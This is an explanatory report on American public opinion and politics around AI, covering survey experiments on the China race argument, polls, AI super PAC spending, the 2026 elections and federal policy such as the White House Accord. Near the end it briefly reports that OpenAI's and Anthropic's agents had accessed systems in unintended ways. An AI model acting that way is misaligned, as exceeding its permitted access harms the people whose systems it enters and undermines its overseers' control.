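Measuring the effect of mentioning China requires a survey experiment, in which researchers randomly assign people to read different wordings or messages and compare their answers. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average beforehand, so a difference larger than chance would produce must come from what they read.

Suppose a pollster asks 500 people whether they support stricter rules for AI, and 60% say yes. Another 500 get the same question with an added warning that strict rules could let China take the lead, and 52% say yes. The difference is 8 points. Two random groups would differ a little even if the warning did nothing, so the pollster works out a margin of error for the difference:

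1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / 500 + 0.52 × 0.48 / 500) ≈ 0.06, or about 6 points

The warning therefore probably lowered support by between 2 and 14 points. The pollster can be fairly confident that it had an effect, but the effect may have been small. If support in the second group had been 56%, the 4-point difference would have been smaller than the margin, and the warning might have had no effect.

The margin of error for a difference between two groups is larger than the margin for either group alone (about 4 points here), because chance affects both groups' results. Newspapers usually print only the margin for a whole poll, which makes small differences between groups look more reliable than they are.

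### The 2018 experiment

The political scientists Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran an experiment of this kind in 2018 with 2,000 American adults and described it in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. All participants first read that analysts believed an "AI arms race" was beginning, with the United States and China investing billions of dollars in AI for surveillance, weapons and cyber operations. Zhang and Dafoe then randomly divided the participants into four groups of about 500. The full messages are in *Appendix B*.

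The first group read nothing more. The second read a nationalist message that the government should invest much more in AI to stay ahead of China. The message quoted a leaked memo in which a senior National Security Council official compared China's effort to the Manhattan Project.

The third group read that in an arms race the two countries might rush to deploy military systems they did not understand, and that a cyber or nuclear conflict could escalate automatically. The message ended with Elon Musk's warning that competition for AI superiority was the most likely cause of a third world war. The fourth group read the same description of the danger, but with a quotation from the physicist Stephen Hawking, who said that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilisation but that, with proper management, researchers could also create it for the good of the world.

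All four groups then gave their views on two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers, even if that meant giving up some of its advantages.

| Message | Invest more: agree | Invest more: disagree | Cooperate: agree | Cooperate: disagree |
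|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 14% | 49% | 16% |
| Stay ahead of China | 48% | 17% | 46% | 19% |
| Arms-race risk (Musk) | 46% | 20% | 50% | 16% |
| Common humanity (Hawking) | 50% | 13% | 51% | 15% |

The nationalist message, which is the closest to what Trump and Cruz say now, did not measurably raise support for military AI. Agreement was about 2 points lower among people who read it than among people who read no message, with a margin of error of about 6 points. The message could still have raised support by a few points, but a gain of 10 points is very unlikely.

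Only the arms-race message with Musk's warning had a clear effect. Zhang and Dafoe reported that it reduced agreement with military investment by 27%. This is the proportional drop in the average answer, scored from 2 for "strongly agree" to −2 for "strongly disagree". The average was modest to begin with, so a small drop was a large proportion of it. The share who agreed fell by only 3 percentage points, well within the margin of error, while the share who disagreed rose by 6, which is more than chance would usually produce.

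Even that effect could be due to chance. Zhang and Dafoe tested three messages on two statements, which makes six comparisons. If none of the messages had any effect, the chance that at least one comparison would pass the usual statistical test would be roughly one in four. The Hawking group also read the same account of the danger and showed no such drop. Perhaps Musk's mention of a world war caused the drop, or Hawking's hopeful ending offset the warning.

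The answers to the two statements were almost unrelated. Their correlation was −0.05, where −1 would mean that support for one policy always came with opposition to the other and 0 would mean no such pattern. Someone who wanted more military AI was about as likely as anyone else to want cooperation with China. The correlation was slightly stronger, at −0.12, in the group that read Musk's warning (*Appendix C*). Those people may have begun to see the policies as alternatives, but only weakly.

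This makes the forced-choice polls harder to interpret. A politician who says America must choose between safety and beating China is describing a conflict that many people do not see until a pollster asks about it.

The experiment is also a limited test of today's argument. Even the first group read about an arms race with China, so the comparison shows the effect of an extra argument, not of mentioning China for the first time. The experiment took place more than four years before ChatGPT was released. It also concerned military spending, and a voter might reject more spending on AI weapons but still accept lighter rules for companies.

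### A larger shift, and a weaker test

America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, found a much larger change when it asked about the pace of AI development. At first, 66% of respondents preferred policies that limit rapid development and 19% preferred policies that allow it. The pollsters then asked them to consider the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI and repeated the question. Support for limiting rapid development fell to 50%, and support for allowing it rose to 33%.

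The results are what one would expect if the race argument worked, though half of the respondents still wanted limits after hearing it. But every respondent heard the argument, and some people change their answer when a pollster repeats a question, while others give the answer they think the pollster wants. A second group that answered twice without hearing about China would have shown how much of the shift came from the argument. The respondents also gave their second answer soon after hearing about the threat, and the effect may have faded by the next day.

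Both studies could still be right. The nationalist message of 2018 was meant to win support for something new, more military investment, while the later question was about removing limits that might help a rival. People may respond more to the second kind of appeal. A randomised version of the New Majority test would be inexpensive and would settle much of this.

Campaign strategists already run randomised tests of other messages about AI. Blue Rose Research compared more than 1,000 videos in survey experiments between January 2025 and March 2026, and found that populist videos about AI increased support for Democrats more than videos on other topics did. The example it gave warned of mass unemployment and promised a guaranteed job to anyone AI replaced. The finding suggests that a message about AI can win over some voters, but it concerns job losses and doesn't show how voters respond to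 the China argument.

### Choosing between proposals in seven countries

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. They used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between packages whose features vary at random.

Each respondent saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each for the workplace, policing and warfare. Each proposal aimed to strengthen either people's safety or technological innovation. Governments or technology firms would write the rules, which would apply nationally or internationally. A respondent might have to choose between national safety rules written by a government and international innovation rules written by companies.

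One such choice is hard to interpret, because the person could have been reacting to any of the three features. But over thousands of pairs, each feature appears equally often with every combination of the others, so researchers can work out how much a feature mattered by comparing how often people chose proposals with it. Respondents also never have to say that they care more about safety than innovation, which some might say only because it sounds responsible.

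Proposals aimed at safety had a 12-point advantage over those aimed at innovation, about four times the effect of either of the other features. This figure somewhat understates the preference, because in about 43% of pairs both proposals had the same aim, so the aim could not affect the choice. The result implies that people chose the safety proposal about six times in ten when the aims differed.

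Americans had one of the strongest preferences for safety among the seven countries, and they also preferred government rules to company ones. The preference for safety was weakest in China, where the difference was too small to rule out chance. Neither Americans nor Chinese favoured international rules over national ones, although people in the other five countries did. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in the two leading AI powers may be protecting their countries' competitive position.

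The experiment tested the race argument only indirectly, because none of the proposals mentioned a rival. The innovation option promised more technology but did not warn that choosing safety would let China win. The results make it hard to argue that Americans support safety only when a pollster words the question to favour it, but they do not show how many would give up safety to stay ahead of China.

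### Who do Americans think is ahead?

Americans are three times as likely to think China is ahead in AI as to think the United States is. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults in June and found that 36% thought China was more advanced, 12% thought the United States was, 18% considered them about equal, and 33% were not sure. Pew varied which country came first in the answers, so their order cannot explain the result.

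Most of these people were probably wrong, since the best American models were some months ahead and American companies had far more computing power. But the impression dates back to at least 2018, when Zhang and Dafoe asked half of their respondents to rate American AI research and the other half to rate China's. Of the first group, 46% rated the American research above average or best in the world, and 53% of the second group said the same of China's (*Appendix B*). The impression is also common abroad. In June 2026, the research firm Public First polled 18,000 people in 15 countries, and most saw China as the more capable (Constantin, 2026, *The world thinks China is winning the AI race*).

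Trump has not persuaded most Republicans that the United States leads China in AI. On the day Pew published its survey results, he said in Washington, "We're leading China. We want to keep it that way" (Seth, 2026, *More Americans think China is world leader in AI, new survey reveals*). In the survey, 17% of Republicans thought the United States was ahead, and 30% thought China was.

Few Americans think their country is ahead of China in AI, which complicates polls that ask whether they would risk America's lead for stricter rules. Some may accept stricter rules because they think there is no lead to lose, while others may reject them because they think the country needs to catch up. A pollster could separate the two groups by first asking who is ahead.

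Believing that China is ahead does not seem enough to make people want to race. Pew Research Center found that 43% of Democrats thought China was more advanced, compared with 30% of Republicans. Yet only 34% of Democrats said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, compared with 54% of Republicans. The gap was wider by age, with 56% of people aged 65 or over saying this and 26% of those under 30.

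Among all adults in Pew's survey, 43% gave the lead that much importance. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) described a more enthusiastic public. In its spring 2025 survey of 2,000 people, 72% rated the importance of American leadership at 6 or more out of 10, and RAND concluded that Americans broadly shared the White House's view of the race. But another 34% in Pew's survey called the lead "somewhat important", and many of them might have chosen 6 or 7 on RAND's scale. Neither organisation asked what people would sacrifice for the lead.

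### Rules for China, rules for America

Much of the public's concern about China turns into support for restricting China. American Compass (2026), a conservative think tank, surveyed 1,000 registered voters with YouGov in May 2026. After reading arguments for and against, 58% chose to prohibit all AI chip sales to China, including 67% of Republicans and 50% of Democrats. American Compass has a stake in the result because it wants to ban sales of advanced AI chips to China, but the TIME article described similar support two years earlier, when 63% of voters wanted to outlaw exports of powerful AI models to potential adversaries.

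People can therefore want to hold China back without wanting lighter rules at home. Most voters also don't want a complete break with China. In the American Compass survey, 66% wanted Trump to seek more economic cooperation when he met Xi, and 12% wanted a hard line.

### Persuasion or party?

The China argument could be changing minds, or it could mainly appeal to people who already agreed with it. The party differences fit the second explanation fairly well. In the American Compass survey, a quarter of voters, including 35% of Democrats, chose the answer that AI is not a race because everyone benefits from technological progress. Winning was "very important" to 49% of Republicans but only 21% of Democrats. When Fox News asked about innovation and the public interest without mentioning China, the parties were only 6 points apart.

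Distrust of China, rather than Trump, could explain that pattern. Republicans in the same survey were much more likely than Democrats to call China a rival or an adversary, and people who distrust China have a reason to worry about Chinese AI whoever is president. RAND found that people's concern about China taking the lead did not vary with how much they knew about AI, which suggests that the concern comes mostly from their general view of China.

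Not every poll shows Republicans putting the race with China first. On Rasmussen's question about the bigger risk, 48% of Republicans and 42% of Democrats chose lightly regulated companies (Napolitan News Service, 2026). The 6-point gap could easily be chance if each party made up about a third of the sample. Even so, Republicans would have answered differently if they had fully adopted the race argument.

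Change Research found majorities for stricter AI rules in March 2025 and again in April 2026, so the China argument had not won over most voters after a year of heavy use by the White House. It may still have had some effect, because worry about AI grew during that year and support for rules might have grown more if nobody had mentioned China.

An experiment could separate persuasion from party loyalty by varying both the argument and the speaker. Some voters would read an unsigned sentence saying that strict rules help China, others would read the same sentence attributed to Trump or to a Democrat, and a control group would not read it at all. If the unsigned sentence moved voters in both parties, the argument itself would be persuasive. If the sentence moved only Republicans, and only under Trump's name, they would be following him. The researchers would also need to ask everyone again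 a few weeks later, because a change in opinion might not last until election day.

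## Do politicians lead or follow voters on AI, and what did the 2026 elections show?

No experiment has yet varied who delivers a message about AI, so the best evidence on whether voters follow politicians is which group changed its mind first. Voters turned against data centres first, and candidates in both parties followed. Trump has not persuaded most Republicans to share his enthusiasm for fast AI development. The November 2026 elections confirmed that data centres are unpopular, but they are much weaker evidence of how voters see superintelligence.

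### What to look for

If voters follow politicians on AI, their opinions should change after a leader they trust takes a position, and Democrats and Republicans should move apart when their leaders disagree. For example, Republicans should have become more favorable to AI after Trump embraced it. If politicians follow voters, public opinion should change first and politicians in both parties should then move in the same direction, especially before an election and on the part of the issue that angers voters most.

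An outside event can also move politicians and voters together. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of about 500 elected county, city and township officials in spring 2022 and about 500 a year later. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 43% to 68% among Republican officials and from 75% to 84% among Democrats. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, and it probably affected officials much as it affected everyone else.

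The parties' officials were still divided over regulation in 2023, though less than in 2022. Hatz and colleagues write that this division could affect voters. They cite research suggesting that when an issue is polarised, people tend to adopt their party leaders' views and rely less on the arguments.

### Trump and his voters

Trump has promoted fast AI development since the first week of his second term. His supporters usually agree with him, but after 20 months most Republicans still thought AI was developing too fast, and far fewer approved of his AI policy than of his performance as president.

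Trump may still have had some effect on voters' views. Liberals have become much more worried about human extinction from AI since 2023, while conservatives have not. Trump may have kept conservatives from growing more worried. Or liberals may have turned against AI because they associate it with him, in which case they too would be responding to a leader, though one they distrust.

Republicans have also heard conflicting advice. A *War Room* listener who disagrees with Trump on AI because they trust Bannon is still following a political figure's lead. Trump's failure to win over his voters therefore shows that his influence is limited, but not that Republicans made up their minds on their own.

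### Candidates and data centres

The order of events is clearer for data centres. Many politicians in both parties had welcomed them for the tax revenue and construction jobs. In late 2025, Axios reported, Sanders became the first member of Congress to support a moratorium on building them, and most of the Democrats reporters asked about the idea rejected it.

Voters were already objecting to data centres in 2025. The centres' effect on electricity bills became a major issue in Georgia's special elections that year, when Democrats took two Republican seats on the commission that regulates utilities, according to *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026). By the summer of 2026, 70% of voters in a Fox News poll said they would oppose an AI data centre in their community.

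Candidates then changed their positions. Mike Rogers, the Republican nominee for the Senate in Michigan, called for a one-year moratorium. Stacy Garrity, the Republican nominee for governor of Pennsylvania, wanted a pause, and Amy Acton, the Democratic nominee for governor of Ohio, wanted a "conditional moratorium". Two Democratic governors who had courted the industry also turned against it. JB Pritzker of Illinois revoked its tax breaks, and Josh Shapiro's administration in Pennsylvania attacked "irresponsible" data centres. Khanna, who had been less willing to stop construction, backed a pause in three states.

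This is what we would expect if politicians were following voters. Both parties moved in the same direction a few months before an election, and the Republicans did so against the wishes of their own party's president. Rogers and Garrity were almost certainly not taking cues from Sanders. But Sanders may have led in a narrower way, by proposing a remedy that other politicians could adopt once their voters were angry enough.

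### Silence on a halt

The same politicians were much more cautious about stopping AI itself. In August 2026 Axios asked nearly 20 possible 2028 Democratic presidential candidates whether they supported Sanders's demand that companies stop building machines humans cannot control. None embraced it, and almost none criticised it. About half did not reply, including Kamala Harris, the California governor Gavin Newsom and the former transportation secretary Pete Buttigieg.

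Rahm Emanuel, a former mayor of Chicago, came closest to objecting. "A pause is fine — but then what?" he asked, before turning to energy policy. Several of the others also preferred to discuss energy. Senators Chris Van Hollen of Maryland and Cory Booker of New Jersey pointed to a bill that would make data centres pay for their own power, and a spokesperson for Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona said no community should have to accept a data centre it didn't want. Only Ocasio-Cortez and Khanna had supported a pause in construction.

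Their caution fits the polls. In a Quinnipiac poll, more voters chose slowing AI down than stopping it, so a candidate who endorsed a halt would go further than most voters. Mocking the idea would offend the many people who are worried. A candidate risks little by saying nothing, because so few voters rank AI among their top issues.

Adam Carlson, a progressive pollster, called Democrats "overly cautious" and thought their caution could hurt them more later. He asked what would happen if Vance became the first major presidential candidate apart from Ocasio-Cortez to support a data centre moratorium. Carlson suspected that Democrats were waiting for the midterm results before taking a position, which would mean they were following voters.

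### An experiment on politicians' stories

Politicians may also keep quiet about AI because talking about it doesn't energise their supporters. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues tested this on 11,418 adults in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024 (*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, 2026).

They randomly assigned 3,304 people to a control group that read no statement. The others each read one of three short statements about AI and automation by an invented politician:

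- **Optimistic.** The technology will raise productivity and create jobs, and the politician promises to promote it.
- **Pessimistic.** It will destroy jobs and make working conditions worse, and the politician promises to protect workers.
- **Balanced.** The future is uncertain and could bring both, so the politician promises to promote the technology and protect workers.

Participants had to correctly answer questions about what they had read before they could continue. The researchers then asked whether politicians should intervene on AI and automation, and whether participants would sign one of three real Change.org petitions, each of which matched one of the statements. In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign a petition. The table gives the change from the control group, in percentage points.

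| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Willing to sign any petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | No clear effect |

The statements shifted opinion about policy in the expected direction, but none made people more willing to act. People who read the balanced statement wanted more from politicians but were less willing to sign. Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicising AI reduces political engagement. Their results support this for the optimistic and balanced statements, but the pessimistic one, which is closest to what Sanders and Bannon say about jobs, did not increase engagement or clearly reduce it.

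The statements mostly weakened people's existing beliefs. Optimists became more worried about job losses after reading the pessimistic or balanced version, and pessimists became less keen on intervention after reading the optimistic one. The fall in willingness to sign came from people who started with no clear view. They may have decided the question was too uncertain to take a side.

These results are discouraging for politicians. Out of 1,000 voters like those in the control group, about 450 would sign a petition before hearing a speech. A balanced speech would reduce that to about 415, and a frightening one would leave it roughly unchanged. When the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, they found no remaining difference in policy preferences between the groups.

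Battiston and colleagues suggest that parties are also cautious because nobody yet knows who will win and who will lose from AI, so a party cannot tell whom to address. They cite earlier research in which promises to protect workers won less support when the threat was automation than when it was immigration or jobs moving abroad.

The experiment provides less evidence about elite cues, because the invented politician had no party and no followers. It covered the economy but left out children, China and human extinction. Public concern has also grown since 2024. Blue Rose Research's later tests of populist videos suggest that a message about AI can change which party people choose even if it doesn't make them more active.

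The researchers' point about uncertainty may explain why candidates spoke so freely about data centres. A planned data centre has a known location, neighbours who expect higher bills, and officials who can refuse a permit, so a candidate knows whom to speak to and what to promise them.

### Two networks of donors

AI companies and their investors tried to influence politicians more directly. Their money went mainly through two networks, each with one super PAC for Democrats and another for Republicans.

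Leading the Future started in August 2025. It wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws, and it planned from the start to support David Sacks's approach, Fortune (2025) reported. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026), an investigation for the research group Bellingcat, reports that it has received $125 million from OpenAI president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, Andreessen Horowitz and the firm's founders. It has a Democratic arm, Think Big, and a Republican arm, American Mission. An offshoot, Build American AI, runs advertisements about legislation instead of candidates, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025).

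Public First formed a few months later to oppose Leading the Future. It wants to keep the states' power to regulate AI, protect whistleblowers at AI companies, and make developers of advanced AI tell the authorities what they are doing. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, leads its Democratic arm, Jobs and Democracy PAC, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, leads its Republican arm, Defending Our Values, according to Citation Needed, Molly White's project on technology money in politics.

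Anthropic has given $40 million to Public First Action, the nonprofit at the centre of this network, which does not have to disclose its donors. The company said it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while others spent heavily against regulation, WYSU (2026) reported. Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending its money on elections, according to Sledge's (2026) analysis for The Intercept, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. Even with that condition, Anthropic's money can free up other donors' money for campaigns by paying for the nonprofit's other work. Amodei also gave $1 million of his own to the network's super PAC.

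### What the advertisements were about

Both networks' ads mostly avoided AI, the subject that brought the networks into politics. Koltai examined more than 300 online video campaigns and found that the ads often did not mention AI. Leading the Future funded one ad praising Ben McAdams, a Democrat in Utah, because he "fought back against MAGA", and another calling Chris Gober, a Republican in Texas, a "MAGA warrior". Public First's super PACs likewise praised or criticised Trump depending on the audience.

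The Texas Tribune (2026) found the same in the Texas primaries, where most of the networks' ads did not explicitly mention AI. Gober's ad said he supported investing in Texas technology to "defeat China". An ad for another Republican, Jessica Steinmann, referred more vaguely to promoting "American innovation", along with supporting the police and making life more affordable.

The race with China featured more on the candidates' websites than in the networks' ads. Steinmann called for fewer regulations so that America could dominate China in AI. Colin Allred, a Democrat whom the safety side supported, proposed controls on chip exports to win the race. Donors, activists and reporters are more likely than ordinary voters to read a candidate's policy page. If the networks had thought the race argument would win over voters, they would probably have used it in more ads.

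Democratic candidates, by contrast, often brought up technology companies in their own ads. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 races for Congress or governor in which at least one side ran ads attacking the industry or promising to hold it to account. Democrats did so in 125 of them and Republicans in 28. In Alaska, the Democratic Senate candidate Mary Peltola blamed data centres for rising bills. In North Carolina, an ad attacked the Republican Laurie Buckhout for having an AI super PAC's support.

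Tech Oversight campaigns against large technology companies and wants Democrats to keep using this message, so it has a stake in making the trend look large. Its search terms included "surveillance" and "kids online", which can appear in ads that have little to do with AI. It may also have missed ads, because its broadcast monitoring did not cover streaming television. The most common themes were the cost of living and corruption, though some candidates warned of AI's dangers.

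Tech Oversight points out that campaigns test messages on voters before paying to broadcast them. If 125 Democratic campaigns chose to attack the industry, their pollsters had probably told them that voters already disliked it.

### Bores and Lasher

The networks' biggest fight was the June primary for a safe Democratic seat in Manhattan. One candidate, the state legislator Alex Bores, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him, and super PACs that favour safety rules spent $19 million to help him, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026).

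Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another state legislator, 39% to 35% with most of the vote counted, the Washington Examiner reported in *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026). Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on data centres. On election night he told the two AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you".

Leading the Future helped defeat its target, but the nominee, Lasher, has much the same views on AI as the candidate it opposed. The result cannot show that voters rejected safety rules, because both leading candidates wanted them. Lasher also had other advantages. According to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*, the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, had chosen him as a successor, and Lasher campaigned on housing and affordability. Former mayor Michael Bloomberg contributed $10 million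 to support him.

The attacks may have helped Bores. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which supports AI safety laws, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026). But Bores also received $19 million of help after that, so it is hard to say how much of his rise came from the backlash.

Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, thought the networks were partly sending a message to other politicians. In his view, Leading the Future was warning lawmakers that it would attack anyone who pushed regulation without consulting the industry, and Public First was telling them that it would help. If he is right, the money could affect how members of Congress vote even when it doesn't change who gets elected, though Lasher did not sound intimidated.

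Results in Utah on the same day were mixed. Doug Fiefia, a Republican whom the White House had pressed to drop an AI transparency bill, won a state Senate race after criticising AI money in politics. But Representative Blake Moore beat a challenger who had attacked his position on Kevin O'Leary's giant data centre. Moore had stressed the importance of data centres to national security and asked for local people to have a say over water, but had not opposed the project.

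### South Carolina and the general election

Sledge found that the networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, about two-fifths of it on Bores's race alone. They then became much more cautious. By the last week of October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that monitors campaign money, thought the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". That may be right, but spending on safe seats is also a cheap way to win favor with future members of Congress.

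Among competitive races in November, AI super PACs spent the most on the Senate race in South Carolina. Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican candidate, Darline Graham, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Graham lost to the Democratic candidate, Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline."

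Public First called the national results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but they look more like a bad year for Republicans. Most of the Republicans whom either network supported in the closest races lost, including those on Public First's side. If voters had been punishing candidates for their links to the anti-regulation network, Public First's Republicans should have done better.

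One widely repeated tally also needs care because it combines AI and cryptocurrency money. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side the two industries supported had lost nine of the first twelve competitive races decided. Cryptocurrency companies supplied about $170 million of the $250 million, according to figures in White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026), including $64 million spent in a failed effort to keep Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat, from returning to the Senate. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 seats. Even Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

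### Forty of 41 measures

The clearest votes on an AI issue took place in towns, cities and counties. On 3 November, people in ten states voted on 41 local measures about data centres, and the side that wanted to limit them won 40 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). Ohio had 21 of the measures and Illinois had seven. Several Ohio towns banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts of power, and others banned all data centres (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Some of these measures passed with at least 70% of the vote.

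These results are better evidence of voters' views on data centres than any candidate's victory, because people were voting only on data centres. But the places were not typical, since people usually organise a ballot measure where a developer has proposed a project or they fear one is coming, and are more likely to do so if they expect to win. Still, opinion across Ohio seems similar, since 71% of residents in an October poll by Bowling Green State University wanted a temporary ban on new data centres.

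Voters' reasons for opposing data centers were mostly local. Betz (2026) mentions electricity bills, land use and local control in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*. Trapnell adds water and the noise of cooling systems and generators. In Texas, the organiser Matthew Rodriguez told Ruddock that rural people resented officials who closed schools for lack of money while "giving billions to data centers".

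Someone with these complaints might be satisfied if the company built its data centre in another state or paid for its own electricity. Neither would reassure a person who fears superintelligence, since an AI that escaped human control would be just as dangerous if its computers were far away. The two groups overlap, but the ballot measures cannot show by how much, because even a voter who wants superintelligence as soon as possible could vote against a noisy data centre nearby.

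### Why Democrats won

*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger over data centres with helping Democrats win control of Congress. The issue was part of many winning campaigns. In Ohio, Brown called his opponent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers". James Talarico, who won a Senate seat in Texas, promised to end the state's sales tax exemption for data centres, and Keisha Lance Bottoms, the new governor-elect of Georgia, wanted to pause their construction.

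But these candidates ran in a very good year for Democrats, and voters had other reasons to be angry. Ruddock mentions the price of groceries and petrol, corruption, and violence by immigration agents, and cautions that statewide victories rarely depend on a single issue. In Michigan's Senate race, the Democrat Abdul El-Sayed beat Rogers. El-Sayed supported local moratoriums and Rogers wanted a one-year moratorium, so voters who disliked data centres could have chosen either man.

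The Georgia result is stronger evidence. In November, Democrats won a third seat on the state's Public Service Commission, giving them control for the first time since 1996. The commission influences electricity bills but has little to do with issues like immigration or abortion. Still, some people probably voted for every Democrat on the ballot.

Researchers could separate the effect of data centres from a general swing to Democrats by comparing counties. If, for example, Democrats gained an average of 8 points in counties with no proposed data centre and 10 points in otherwise similar counties with one, data centres might explain the extra 2 points but not the other 8. This assumes that both groups of counties would have swung by the same amount without the proposals. They may not have, because developers look for cheap land and plentiful power, and counties that have them may differ from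 the others in ways that affect voting.

Politicians don't usually wait for such studies. Two days after the election, Stanciuc reported that Ed Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, had warned technology executives to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas" they would receive. Markey took the result as permission to investigate the companies, whatever voters meant by it.

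## What has each framing changed in government policy?

In Washington, the race framing has led to orders and rules that agencies or companies must obey, while the danger framing has led mostly to voluntary promises. Several states have passed binding laws based on the danger framing. Until Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, federal AI policy consists mainly of what Trump has ordered and what companies have promised him. Markey's subpoenas must also wait until then.

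Politicians can also decide first and find an argument afterwards. If they wanted the same policy before they began using the argument, the framing probably did not cause the decision. The framing probably did matter if they acted on it against their own interests.

### The order against state laws

On 11 December 2025, five months after the Senate dropped the ban on state AI laws, Trump signed an executive order to fight those laws, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). His main justification was that the country is "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and that to win, American companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". He also gave reasons unrelated to China. He argued that fifty sets of rules are hard on start-ups, that some states regulate business beyond their borders, and that a Colorado law against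 "algorithmic discrimination" might force AI models to give false answers.

An executive order binds federal agencies but cannot repeal a state law, so Trump's order relies on pressure. It gave the attorney general 30 days to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department had 90 days to list "onerous" state laws, and states on the list would lose access to part of the money in a federal broadband programme. Other agencies were to consider similar conditions for their own grants. A state that already had such a law could still qualify if it agreed not to enforce the law while it received the money.

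Trump also told his advisers to draft a bill for Congress that would override state AI laws. The bill was to exempt state laws on child safety, data centre infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms) and a state's own use of AI. The child safety exception addresses a main complaint of the Republicans who had fought the ban, so the danger framing may have narrowed what Trump asked for. But the exceptions apply only to the proposed bill and do not stop the Justice Department from suing over the same laws. The White House published its proposal in 2026. According to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), it would override state laws without creating a new regulator. Congress has not enacted it.

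In this case the race framing mostly justified a decision that Trump's allies had already made. They had been trying to override state laws since at least May 2025, and Cruz had used the same broadband programme as leverage that June. The order did not depend on any new evidence about China.

### A voluntary review

In May 2026 Bannon and other Trump allies asked the president to require tests of frontier models. That month Trump shelved an order that would have gone further on testing than the cybersecurity order he signed on 2 June. His administration also drew up a voluntary framework under which the government reviews frontier models.

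The government kept the framework confidential. On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and its allies told Trump in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) that the framework "must be public". Secrecy is useful because a published list of tests for hacking ability could help hackers, but it also prevents outsiders from knowing what a model has to do to fail, or what happens if it does.

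The June order accepts part of the danger framing, since a government has little reason to review a model for cybersecurity unless it thinks the model could do harm. Keeping the review voluntary fits the race framing, in which delays at home help China. In *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (Roll Call, 2026), Hawley said he was glad the administration was doing some testing informally but wanted to "put a little more process around it".

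### The White House Accord

Three months later, Trump still publicly opposed new rules. On 14 September, after employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had warned that their own products could threaten human survival, he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He added that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over the companies. The next day, Johnson said that the companies "can self-police" and that he and Trump were summoning their leaders to the White House.

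On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, two of the biggest builders of data centres, did not sign. The one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). The companies also promised to work to ensure that their AI does not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (Reuters, in The Straits Times, 2026).

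Trump called the Accord "morally binding", which means no one can enforce it in court. He compared it to a constitution and said it was "a form of protection". Amodei said it was only "a start". The Accord mentions future "laws or regulations", but only vaguely. On the same day, Trump signed an order requiring federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

The Accord is the best example of the danger framing influencing Trump. Its promise about hacking describes what OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents had just done. Signing it was awkward for Trump, who had called the fears a hoax two weeks earlier. The incidents put pressure on him, but so did public opinion and the midterms, which were five weeks away. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

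The danger framing had much less influence on the Accord's form. Johnson had already described self-policing as the answer, citing the race with China. Political donations may also have made Trump more lenient. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump, and Brockman attended the meeting on 29 September.

### Dates for the promises

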